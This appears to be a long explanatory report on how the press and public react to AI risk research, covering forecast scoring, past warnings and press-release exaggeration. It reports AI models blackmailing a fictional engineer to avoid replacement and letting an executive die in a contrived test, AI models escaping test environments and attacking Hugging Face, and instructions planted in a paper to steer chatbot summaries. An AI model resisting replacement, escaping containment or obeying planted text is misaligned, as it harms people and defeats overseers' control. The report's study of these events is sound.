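# Predicting how the public and the media will react to research on AI risk

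## What is being predicted, and how can a prediction be scored?

AI risk researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, whether through today's chatbots or through future systems that escape human control. They often write for readers outside their field, because journalists, voters and governments decide much of what happens next. A reaction forecast is a prediction, made before publication, of how the media or the public will respond. A researcher makes one, even if she doesn't write it down, when she briefs a reporter or leaves a frightening number out of an abstract.

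A researcher with a finished draft and an alarming result can post it at once as a preprint, before peer review, or wait most of a year for a journal. She can also hold it until the news makes it topical, or keep it to herself, though trying to keep something quiet sometimes spreads it (the Streisand effect). In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, had a study of people who wrote essays using ChatGPT. *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025), an article in TIME, reports that she released it before review because she feared that within six to eight months some policymaker would propose a "GPT kindergarten". In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, another researcher described holding a finished paper for months, until OpenAI released GPT-4, for the sake of good timing.

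### From the paper to the public

A finding usually reaches the public in stages. The researchers write a paper, and their institution writes a press release. A journalist writes a story, an editor adds a headline, and readers share the headline on social media. If enough readers share it, public opinion may shift, and politicians may respond.

Most papers drop out at an early stage. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, matched 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019 against records of media mentions. Mainstream outlets had covered 3.3 percent of them, and Twitter (now X) users had posted 27.5 percent. Papers don't always pass through the stages in order. Of the papers that mainstream outlets covered, 81.8 percent also appeared on Twitter, but only 9.8 percent of the papers on Twitter had any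 mainstream coverage. Even a correct prediction of heavy social media attention is therefore a poor guide to newspaper coverage.

News coverage increases discussion on social media, though the experimental evidence here comes from political communication, not AI risk. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small outlets and had groups of them publish stories on agreed subjects, on dates the researchers picked at random. The stories added 13,166 Twitter posts on the broad policy area over the following week, equal to about 62.7 percent of one day's normal volume.

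Public opinion is easy to measure, but it is hard to attribute to particular causes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on 8 October that an AP-NORC poll put the share of Americans who hold that view at 64 percent. That figure doesn't show how much any one paper contributed to it, or how much the September 2026 resignation of an Anthropic researcher did.

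### Four outcomes that come apart

The question "Will it land?" covers at least four different outcomes. Reach is how many people see a publication or coverage of it. Accuracy of coverage is how closely coverage matches what the researchers found. Persuasive effect is how much a message changes people's beliefs or attitudes, measured against people who did not see it. Backlash is a hostile response that leaves the publisher's cause or standing worse off than not publishing would have.

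Kosmyna's study did very well on reach and badly on accuracy. Her team split 54 adults into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google's search engine or with no tool at all, while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the lowest engagement. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists CNN, Nature, CBS News and The New Yorker among the outlets that took it up. According to the newsletter post *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, a single Twitter thread about the study drew some 17 million impressions in 24 hours. (An impression is one display on one screen, so the number of people was smaller.)

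The same newsletter complained that the thread's "47% reduction" in brain connectivity was not the researchers' conclusion. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm", and list other phrases to avoid, including "terrifying findings". The software developer Willison (2025) wrote within days of the release that the paper had "attracted a lot of low quality coverage". Axios used the term in its headline, *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025), even though the article quotes the request to avoid "brain rot". TIME had to withdraw a paragraph about which version of ChatGPT the paper named, after confusion that began with a typo in the paper.

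Reporters don't deserve all the blame, because Kosmyna told TIME that "developing brains are at the highest risk", which a reader could fairly take to mean harm. The Media Lab's own post also described the headlines as highlighting the study's core finding. Kosmyna did predict one reaction correctly. She expected people to ask chatbots to summarize the paper, so she planted instructions in it that would steer a language model towards a single table, and several social media users did use chatbots to summarize it. Those instructions are about the closest thing to a written forecast in this episode.

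None of this shows whether anybody changed their mind about ChatGPT. People can hear a claim without believing it, as a case from outside AI shows. A prophecy based on a comic artist's dream said that a great disaster would strike Japan on 5 July 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed Japanese adults online two days before that date and again five days after it. Of the 359 who answered both times, 318 had heard of the prophecy, and only five of those rated their belief at 5 or more on a seven-point scale. Yet people in Hong Kong reportedly cancelled so many trips that arrivals in Japan fell by more than 30 percent. A forecaster who predicted only that the rumour would spread would have been right in both places, but would have missed the more important difference in how people responded to it.

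### Putting a number on a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a yes-or-no question, a deadline and a probability, as in "There is a 20 percent chance that at least one national newspaper will cover this paper within 30 days." A forecast like "This will make a splash" can't be scored because it has none of these.

A sensible forecast starts with the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases, but it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. The figure of 3.3 percent covers all of science. In *Disciplinary Variations in Altmetric Coverage of Scholarly Articles* (2019), 0.5 percent of engineering articles had a news mention, compared with 4.9 percent in the social sciences and 7.5 percent in medicine. A paper on chatbots and mental health could plausibly belong to any of those fields. Yang and colleagues found that the top 50 universities produced 21.3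 percent of papers and received 42.7 percent of mainstream coverage, so a forecaster might roughly double the base rate for a paper from one of them. All these counts predate ChatGPT and are probably too low for AI papers now.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives many papers a 20 percent chance of coverage, about one in five of them should get it. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell about 7 percent of the time when the forecaster had put its chance below 20 percent, and about half the time when the forecaster had put it at 80 percent or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from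 dry ones, but they were poorly calibrated because the high probabilities were much too high.

Brier's paper also introduced the score that now carries his name. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the modern form for yes-or-no events:

Brier score = the mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a perfectly wrong one scores 1. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

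Suppose a press officer gives each of five papers an 80 percent chance of no national coverage, and only one is covered. Her penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the four that aren't covered and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the one that is. The total is 0.80, so her mean score is 0.16, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

She did better than a forecaster who always says 50 percent, and her calibration was perfect. But she gave all five papers the same probability, so her forecasts had no discrimination, meaning they didn't distinguish the covered paper from the ignored ones. A colleague who had given the four ignored papers a 95 percent chance of being ignored, and the covered one a 30 percent chance, would have scored 0.02. Five papers is also a very small test. If one more had made the news, her score would have been 0.28, worse than always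 saying 50 percent.

A forecaster minimizes her expected score under this rule by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. Brier pointed out that a forecaster with no skill does best by stating the base rate, not by predicting the most likely weather with certainty every time.

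Low Brier scores are easy to get when the outcome is rare. Anyone who gave every paper in the Yang collection a 3.3 percent chance of mainstream coverage would score about 0.03 without knowing anything about the individual papers. Forecasters therefore also use a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecaster. Zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse. The press officer's Brier score of 0.16 gives her a skill score of 0.36 relative to someone who always says 50 percent. Her skill score is zero relative to someone who gives every paper a 20 percent chance because one in five of them makes the news.

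### Why almost nobody has a score

Scoring a forecast is easy, but few people write down their forecasts of how others will react to AI risk research. The closest exception is a follow-up post to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, in which the AI Futures Project answered its critics. The group predicted that only 4 percent of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even after AI systems had become advanced hackers, reasoning that climate change had drawn 1 percent. Anyone will be able to check that figure, but it has no probability attached. To calculate a Brier score, the group would have needed to predict something like "below 8 percent, with 80 percent confidence". The forecast is also about how people will react to AI, not to a publication about it.

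Backlash is harder to score, because hardly anyone says beforehand what would count. Axios noted that critics had attacked Kosmyna's study for its design, its small size and its reliance on EEG. Forecasters could call that backlash or ordinary scientific argument, depending on which they had predicted. To prevent this, a forecaster has to name a specific event in advance, such as a funder withdrawing or a five-point fall in trust among a particular group in a particular survey.

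Even then, we can't tell whether there was a backlash, because backlash means an outcome worse than not publishing would have brought, and nobody can observe that alternative once a paper is out. King, Schneer and White addressed this by choosing publication dates at random, so that they could compare them with similar dates without the stories. A laboratory with several finished papers could in principle do the same, but a single alarming paper has no comparable paper to hold back. Research on the news media faces a similar problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) explain that valid control groups are hard to find for good newspapers because those newspapers try to print the truth. They needed the cooperation of a major outlet to run their four experiments.

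Without a record of their predictions, people rely on memory, which shifts towards whatever happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes giving students short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asking how likely each of four endings was. Some students read no ending, while others read one of the four, presented as true. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, compared with 57.2 percent among those who read that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Other students, told to answer as if they did not know the ending, still overestimated what they would have known.

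The replication record for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the effect again, both between groups and within the same people. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants' memory of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable it had been fell. The claim that everything looks obvious afterwards is therefore too strong. But the shift in memory is what distorts scoring, because it makes remembered predictions seem more accurate than they were.

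The Japanese survey found this effect outside the laboratory. On 3 July, respondents' average belief in the prophecy was 2.18 on the seven-point scale. When Sakakibara and Ozono asked the same people only a week later what they had believed on 3 July, the average was modestly lower, at 1.89. The stronger believers also extended the period in which a disaster would count as fulfilling the prophecy, and a forecaster who predicts backlash without a deadline can do the same.

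Recollections of what the AI risk field expected have this weakness too. After ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, several contributors to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* explained what they had foreseen. One commenter objected to the "massive hindsight bias going on here", and the original poster agreed completely.

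## How well has the field foreseen reactions to its warnings?

AI risk researchers have had two surges of public attention, one in the spring of 2023 and a much larger one in September 2026. Many of their other warnings drew little notice. Hardly anyone wrote down a prediction of how the public would react in any of these cases, so the evidence consists of how people spent their time beforehand, a few comments with known dates, and what people said once they knew the result. Statements made afterwards are the most common kind of evidence and, because of hindsight bias, the least reliable.

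### The surge of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months AI was front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

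No major laboratory paused. The letter requested a pause but gave no estimate of whether anyone would comply, so this was not a failed forecast. The one-sentence statement contained no prediction either.

The closest the field came to reviewing its lack of preparation was a LessWrong discussion that summer. The original poster asked why people who had worried about AI for about twenty years had no accessible material, media training or policy advocates ready when the public took an interest. Those who replied disagreed about both the facts and who was to blame.

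Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had seen a flood of interest coming in 2022. He expected language models to pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in about 2023, and thought Google would then see AI as a threat to its search engine. Before ChatGPT, he had also noticed that well-connected guests at a rich person's party were growing much more anxious about AI. So he cut back his technical work to spend the time on outreach and introductory documents.

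This claim of foresight is the best supported in the discussion, because a change of work leaves evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Hendrycks also noted that one project, a newsletter, began only in 2023, and he claimed no credit for it. But he gave no probability, and we don't know how many other trends he planned around that didn't happen.

Another researcher had expected for at least a couple of years that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would go mainstream and that the quality of debate would then fall. The speed was a surprise, because this researcher had assumed that the field's demands would grow gradually as more people were persuaded. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. The correct prediction was of limited use here because the decision about what to prepare depended on the timing.

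Several contributors traced the lack of preparation to a mistaken theory of how AI would arrive. In the early 2000s, many people in the field expected a small team working in isolation to build a powerful system, after which events would move too fast for anyone else to react. If that had been right, public opinion would hardly have mattered. Another contributor pointed out that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered far more to ordinary people than AI, with no sign that this would change so suddenly.

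A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled seeing, around 2019, a decent chance that "AI ethics" researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, and "AI safety" researchers would quarrel openly once worries about AI went mainstream. The proposed remedy was for the two groups to attend each other's conferences and write papers in each other's vocabulary, but nobody had time to do this. The forecast proved correct when the pause letter appeared and prominent critics from the ethics side attacked it within days. A plan at the same institute to test public messages about catastrophic risk also lapsed because there was no one to run it.

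Some contributors disagreed that the warnings had failed. One pointed to credible signatories, sympathetic articles in nearly every mainstream Western newspaper, polls that showed a receptive public, and British government funding for AI safety. These came soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded work on AI risk. The contributor argued that only someone who believed survival required strict international treaties could call the year an utter failure. I think both sides could be right, because nobody had written down in 2022 what would count as success.

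The discussion also contains a few forecasts tied to specific dates. One contributor thought that some candidate in the 2024 US presidential election would "almost certainly" seize on AI, and that it might become a central issue. AI did not become a central issue in that election, though the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which may or may not count as seizing on it. AI did become a central issue one election later, in the November 2026 midterms, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which attributed this to concerns about electricity bills and jobs.

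Another contributor saw "enormous untapped potential" in a populist movement against AI, with possibly millions of supporters. That forecast has held up well, but it had no deadline or threshold, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

### "The AI Doc"

In March 2026 the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about the risks of AI. It had a mixed reception, and Roher told the Wall Street Journal in September that he had expected the film to have a bigger impact.

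Roher said this six months later, and no earlier statement is available to compare it with. But hindsight bias would normally lead a director whose film had disappointed to remember expecting less, which makes his account somewhat more believable. It is still too vague to score, because "impact" could mean ticket sales, reviews or new laws.

In the second week of September, friends and family began calling Roher to ask how worried they should be. His film was about to arrive on Netflix. The public would have paid it far more attention if he had held it until then, but in March he knew of no coming event to wait for. The researcher who held back a finished paper until the release of GPT-4 had an easier decision, because that release was clearly coming.

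### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, prompted those calls. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and had been at Anthropic for four months, Axios' *Scoop* reported, and he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He had almost no public profile.

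Coxon made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile first published in the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he gave the Journal an exclusive before announcing anything himself.

The most detailed timeline comes from Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile newsletter column that treats the affair as a bid for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Its times are more useful than its argument. The Journal published at 7:46 pm Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, a few minutes earlier than planned. At 8:04 pm Coxon posted the first of seven messages on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the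 decade". He released no documents and described no hidden incident.

Three people who work on AI policy or forecasting shared the thread within 15 minutes. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and whose interview on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Coxon appeared on CNN that evening.

Eighty-three minutes after the first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

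Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, then put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) named two more Anthropic safety researchers who backed the account, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, though according to the Journal's profile, Benton had left Anthropic in late August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

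Politicians responded within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon on the morning of 9 September, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois followed 42 minutes later. Lichtenberg reported that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Within days the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow. President Trump and the Chinese government were dismissive.

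Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence five days before the resignation, as Amuse on X pointed out. Anyone who knew about the bill could have guessed that its sponsors would quote a well-known insider who supported their case. A supportive comment from Cruz, a Republican, was much harder to predict.

"I don't think anybody expected the thread to go as viral as it did," Coxon told the Journal, adding that nobody could have manufactured such a response. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with Coxon about extinction but also wrote that the discussion had travelled further than even the most seasoned commentators would have predicted.

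Coxon had a reason to say that the scale of the reaction surprised him, because critics were accusing him of taking part in a planned campaign. Yet his preparations fit his account fairly well. He arranged an exclusive with a national newspaper, so he presumably expected national coverage, but the same preparations would have made sense for a story that lasted two days. Nobody has produced an earlier message in which he or his advisers predicted the scale.

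### How much larger was it?

Two earlier resignations are natural comparisons. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Both counts come from Lichtenberg.

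Coxon's total stood at more than 123 million views after 24 hours, according to Amuse on X. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that it had passed 150 million about 44 hours after the first post. The blogger paddo (2026) put it at 169 million on 13 September in *I Agree With Jacob*. Nearly three quarters of the views in the first five days therefore came on the first day.

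Coxon had about 28 times as many views as Leike (169 million against 6.1 million), or 16 times as many using the rounder figure of 100 million. The fair comparison with Sharma is at around 48 hours, when Coxon had at least 150 times as many views.

A forecaster on 7 September who knew only the two earlier counts would have expected a few million views. The geometric mean of 6.1 million and 1 million, a reasonable midpoint for numbers that vary by multiples, is about 2.5 million. Coxon's thread got 68 times as many. His surprise doesn't show that he judged the public poorly, because a careful forecaster using the available record would have been just as wrong. But the forecast needed a wide range, since the two earlier counts differed by a factor of six.

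These ratios are only approximate. Views on X, like impressions, count how many times a post is displayed, not how many people see it. The Associated Press overlooked this in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), which gave the figure as more than 100 million people. X may also have changed how it recommends posts between 2024 and 2026, which would alter the count even if public interest stayed the same.

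Evidence from outside X confirms that the surge was real. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI got more than ten times its usual views, a record for that page. His publisher told Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book had sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, a small safety nonprofit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one for $40,000.

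It is much less clear how many people changed their minds. The same Journal report in the Hindustan Times describes a counsellor in Detroit who sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, and others thought she was "the weird friend". An executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives that Thursday and found none who took the threat to humanity seriously. These are anecdotes from the newspaper that broke the story, but they show why 169 million views can't be used to measure persuasion.

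### Why this warning and not the others?

A good explanation has to identify something that was present in September 2026 and missing, or weaker, when similar warnings got little response. Leike and Sharma are one comparison, but a July 2026 open letter is a better one. It urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Together they had far more authority than Coxon, but Lichtenberg judged that they drew a weaker political response than Coxon did.

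**Recent hacking by AI systems.** Coxon himself favoured this explanation. When WIRED asked why he had attracted so much attention, he called it "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent cases of AI models escaping from test environments. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from one and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week later, and a fourth such incident in the week of the resignation. Lambert's Interconnects also suggests that earlier warnings came when conditions were less favourable for them to spread, and that the events of 2026 changed those conditions.

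Leike and Sharma had no such incidents to point to, so the explanation fits those two cases. It fits the July letter badly, because the signatories wrote just after the escape and still got a smaller response. People may have needed time to absorb the incidents, or a person to associate with them. Either way, anyone could have known about the incidents. In July, *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, described the attack as the kind of concrete event that would hopefully make the public and politicians take the issue seriously after years of warnings with little effect. The article gave no probability or date, but it appeared about seven weeks before the surge.

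Lichtenberg gives the most space to anger over data centres. Trackers including Gallup found that in February and March 2026 American opinion on data centres moved from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre. In the first quarter, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

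All of that was public months ahead. But the anger was about power bills and land, and it isn't obvious why that would make people receptive to a claim about extinction. Lichtenberg offers no survey of people who shared the thread to show a connection. "The AI Doc" also fits this theory poorly, because it came out in March, just as opinion turned, and still disappointed its director. Sharma resigned at almost the same time and reached about a million views. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the anger had grown by September and may have made politicians quicker to respond.

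When someone leaves a company with a grim warning, readers can suspect a grudge. In this case, the company's head of alignment science, who still works there, publicly agreed within an hour and a half, which made a grudge harder to suspect. Forlini thought that this response underscored the gravity of the warning. Neither earlier resignation is known to have drawn a similar response, although the July letter involved many insiders.

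It is hard to tell how much the staff posts added to the thread's reach and how much they resulted from it, because staff may have spoken up when the thread was already spreading. A view count from 9:27 pm would help, but the published counts start much later. Outsiders could not have predicted Hubinger's post. Coxon was better placed to do so, because he wrote in the thread that he had heard senior people express these fears privately, and he could have asked some of them whether they would say so publicly.

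**Press coordination.** *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". There was certainly some organization. Besides the exclusive and the quick shares, a communications firm with clients in AI safety was trying to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, according to a report by the news site Pirate Wires, summarized in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties.

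Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to amplify the thread, and calls this normal practice. Coordination explains the thread's fast start but not its scale, because organized launches are common and almost none reach 100 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, announced his departure from Google through the New York Times in 2023. Coordination was the proposed cause that the participants could most easily have known about beforehand, since they arranged it, but by Coxon's account they were still surprised.

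Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon said that the technology could kill everyone within about four years, so I think Lichtenberg is wrong to call their posts nearly identical. Lambert thinks fear is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from. Coxon had also given up his unvested shares, so critics could not easily accuse him of promoting Anthropic's stock before its public offering. But Soares had already put an equally stark claim in the title of a book, and he told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now". Stark wording alone was therefore not enough to draw wide attention, though a forecaster could have judged the wording in advance. Tests of such messages are covered later in this report.

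**Chance** is the explanation that gives a forecaster the least to work with. Lichtenberg describes two kinds of cascade, in which people adopt or pass on something because others visibly have. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it. In an information cascade, people stop weighing their own judgment and copy the crowd. A true claim can start either kind as easily as a false one. A post that happens to get enough attention early, perhaps because of which accounts shared it first, may then spread much further than an almost identical post that didn't.

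Chance could also have played a part, even if everything above is right, because a primed public makes a cascade more likely but doesn't make any particular one certain. We can't rerun 8 September to see how often the thread would have spread widely, but researchers have run experiments like that with other material, which the next section describes.

I think the hacking incidents and the public mood made a large reaction to some warning in the second half of 2026 fairly likely, and that a forecaster could have said so in August. Probably no one could have predicted which warning it would be, or whether it would reach 20 million views or 170 million. I'm not very confident in this, because such reactions easily look foreseeable in hindsight.

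Even a complete record of predictions would not have taught us much from this one case. Lichtenberg counts five notable exits or mass statements since 2023, one of which took off. A forecaster who gave each a 2 percent chance of taking off would have a Brier score of 0.19, and one who gave each a 20 percent chance would have 0.16. The gap is small, and the better forecaster would have needed a reason to say 20 percent when none of the first four had taken off.

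### Expectations and outcomes

The table compares the expectations described above with what happened. It also includes the AI Futures Project's forecast about Gallup's poll, the only numerical prediction in the table.

| Expectation | Who held it | Outcome | Recorded in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest in AI risk would surge | Dan Hendrycks, in 2022 | It surged in spring 2023 | No written forecast cited, but he says he changed his work in 2022 |
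| AI risk would become mainstream, and the field's demands would grow gradually | A LessWrong contributor | It became mainstream within months | No, recalled in 2023 |
| AI ethics and AI safety researchers might quarrel openly | A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, around 2019 | Critics attacked the pause letter within days | No, recalled in 2023 |
| A candidate would seize on AI in the 2024 election, and it might be a central issue | A LessWrong contributor, in 2023 | Not central in 2024, but central in the 2026 midterms | Yes, as "almost certainly" for the first part |
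| A populist movement against AI could have millions of supporters | A LessWrong contributor, in 2023 | Most Americans opposed local data centres by 2026 | Yes, without a date or threshold |
| "The AI Doc" would have a bigger impact | Daniel Roher, in the Hindustan Times | Mixed reception in March 2026 | No, stated in September 2026 |
| The Hugging Face attack would, with luck, move the public and politicians | Dagens PS, in July 2026 | A surge came in September, after Coxon's thread | Yes, as a hope |
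| Coxon's resignation would be national news | Coxon, to judge by his exclusive | It was | Only through his preparations |
| Coxon's thread would not spread as far as it did | Coxon, and Lambert in Interconnects | 169 million views in five days | No, stated afterwards |
| Only 4 percent will name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027 | AI Futures Project | Not yet known | Yes, without a probability |

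## What decides whether research is covered and how far it spreads?

Press officers and journalists decide whether a paper becomes news, and readers then decide whether to pass the story on. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly with health news, pop songs and social media posts, and rarely with research on AI risk.

### Getting into the news

The most detailed data on the press come from British health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected all 462 press releases about health-related studies that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They matched each release to its journal article and to any stories in the national press, 668 in total.

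About half of the releases led to at least one story, compared with the base rates given earlier of 3.3 percent for all papers and 7.5 percent for medicine. The gap suggests that much of the selection happens before journalists are involved, when press offices decide which papers deserve a release. The gap doesn't show how much a release helps, because press officers presumably pick the papers they expect to make news.

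Individual press offices can also differ greatly from the average. One university got coverage for 8 percent of its releases and another for 87 percent, so a researcher who wants a base rate should ask her own press office what share of its recent releases led to a story.

### How exaggeration gets in

Sumner and colleagues looked for three kinds of claims that went beyond the journal article: advice to readers that was more direct than anything in the article; conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations; and causal claims based on correlations. For example, if a study found that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" went further than the data, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" went further still.

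| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of stories with it, if the release had it | Share of stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but news stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. For causal claims, 81 percent of stories exaggerated when the release did, compared with 18 percent when it did not, an odds ratio of about 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about humans.

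These figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But copying is a likely explanation. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports that journalists have to write more in less time and routinely use material from releases, often without checking it enough.

Sumner and colleagues found no clear evidence that exaggeration in a press release makes coverage more likely. Releases with exaggerated advice got coverage 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the rest. The difference was also about seven percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a benefit of 20 points or more.

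Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off either. Press releases that included a caveat about a causal claim got coverage 69 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those without one, though few releases had any. A scientist who leaves out a limitation because she expects it to prevent coverage has little evidence for that prediction.

### The blackmail study

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with a 120-page safety report. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

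On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study that tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers at length. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. They called their most extreme scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, "extremely contrived".

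The same researchers wrote that the consistency across developers was a sign of "a more fundamental risk", and that the models had "calculated" harmful behaviour as the best path. A journalist could therefore quote Anthropic for both the alarming claims and the caveats.

The articles mostly included the caveats, but the headlines often left them out. Nolan's article explains the forced choice, but its headline gives the 96 percent figure without saying that the setting was fictional. The figure is accurate for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the lowest rate Nolan lists is 79 percent. But someone who reads only the headline could take 96 percent for the rate at which chatbots blackmail people. FOX 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, also omits the fictional setting, which the text of the article mentions.

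Coverage of the first test in May had followed a similar pattern. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recalled headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had the "ability to deceive". An article in Fortune (2025) described the test as "fictional and highly contrived", but well below the headline. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) was an exception. The words "in simulations" take up little space and qualify the headline as "in mice" would qualify one about a new drug. These few articles can't show how common each kind of headline was.

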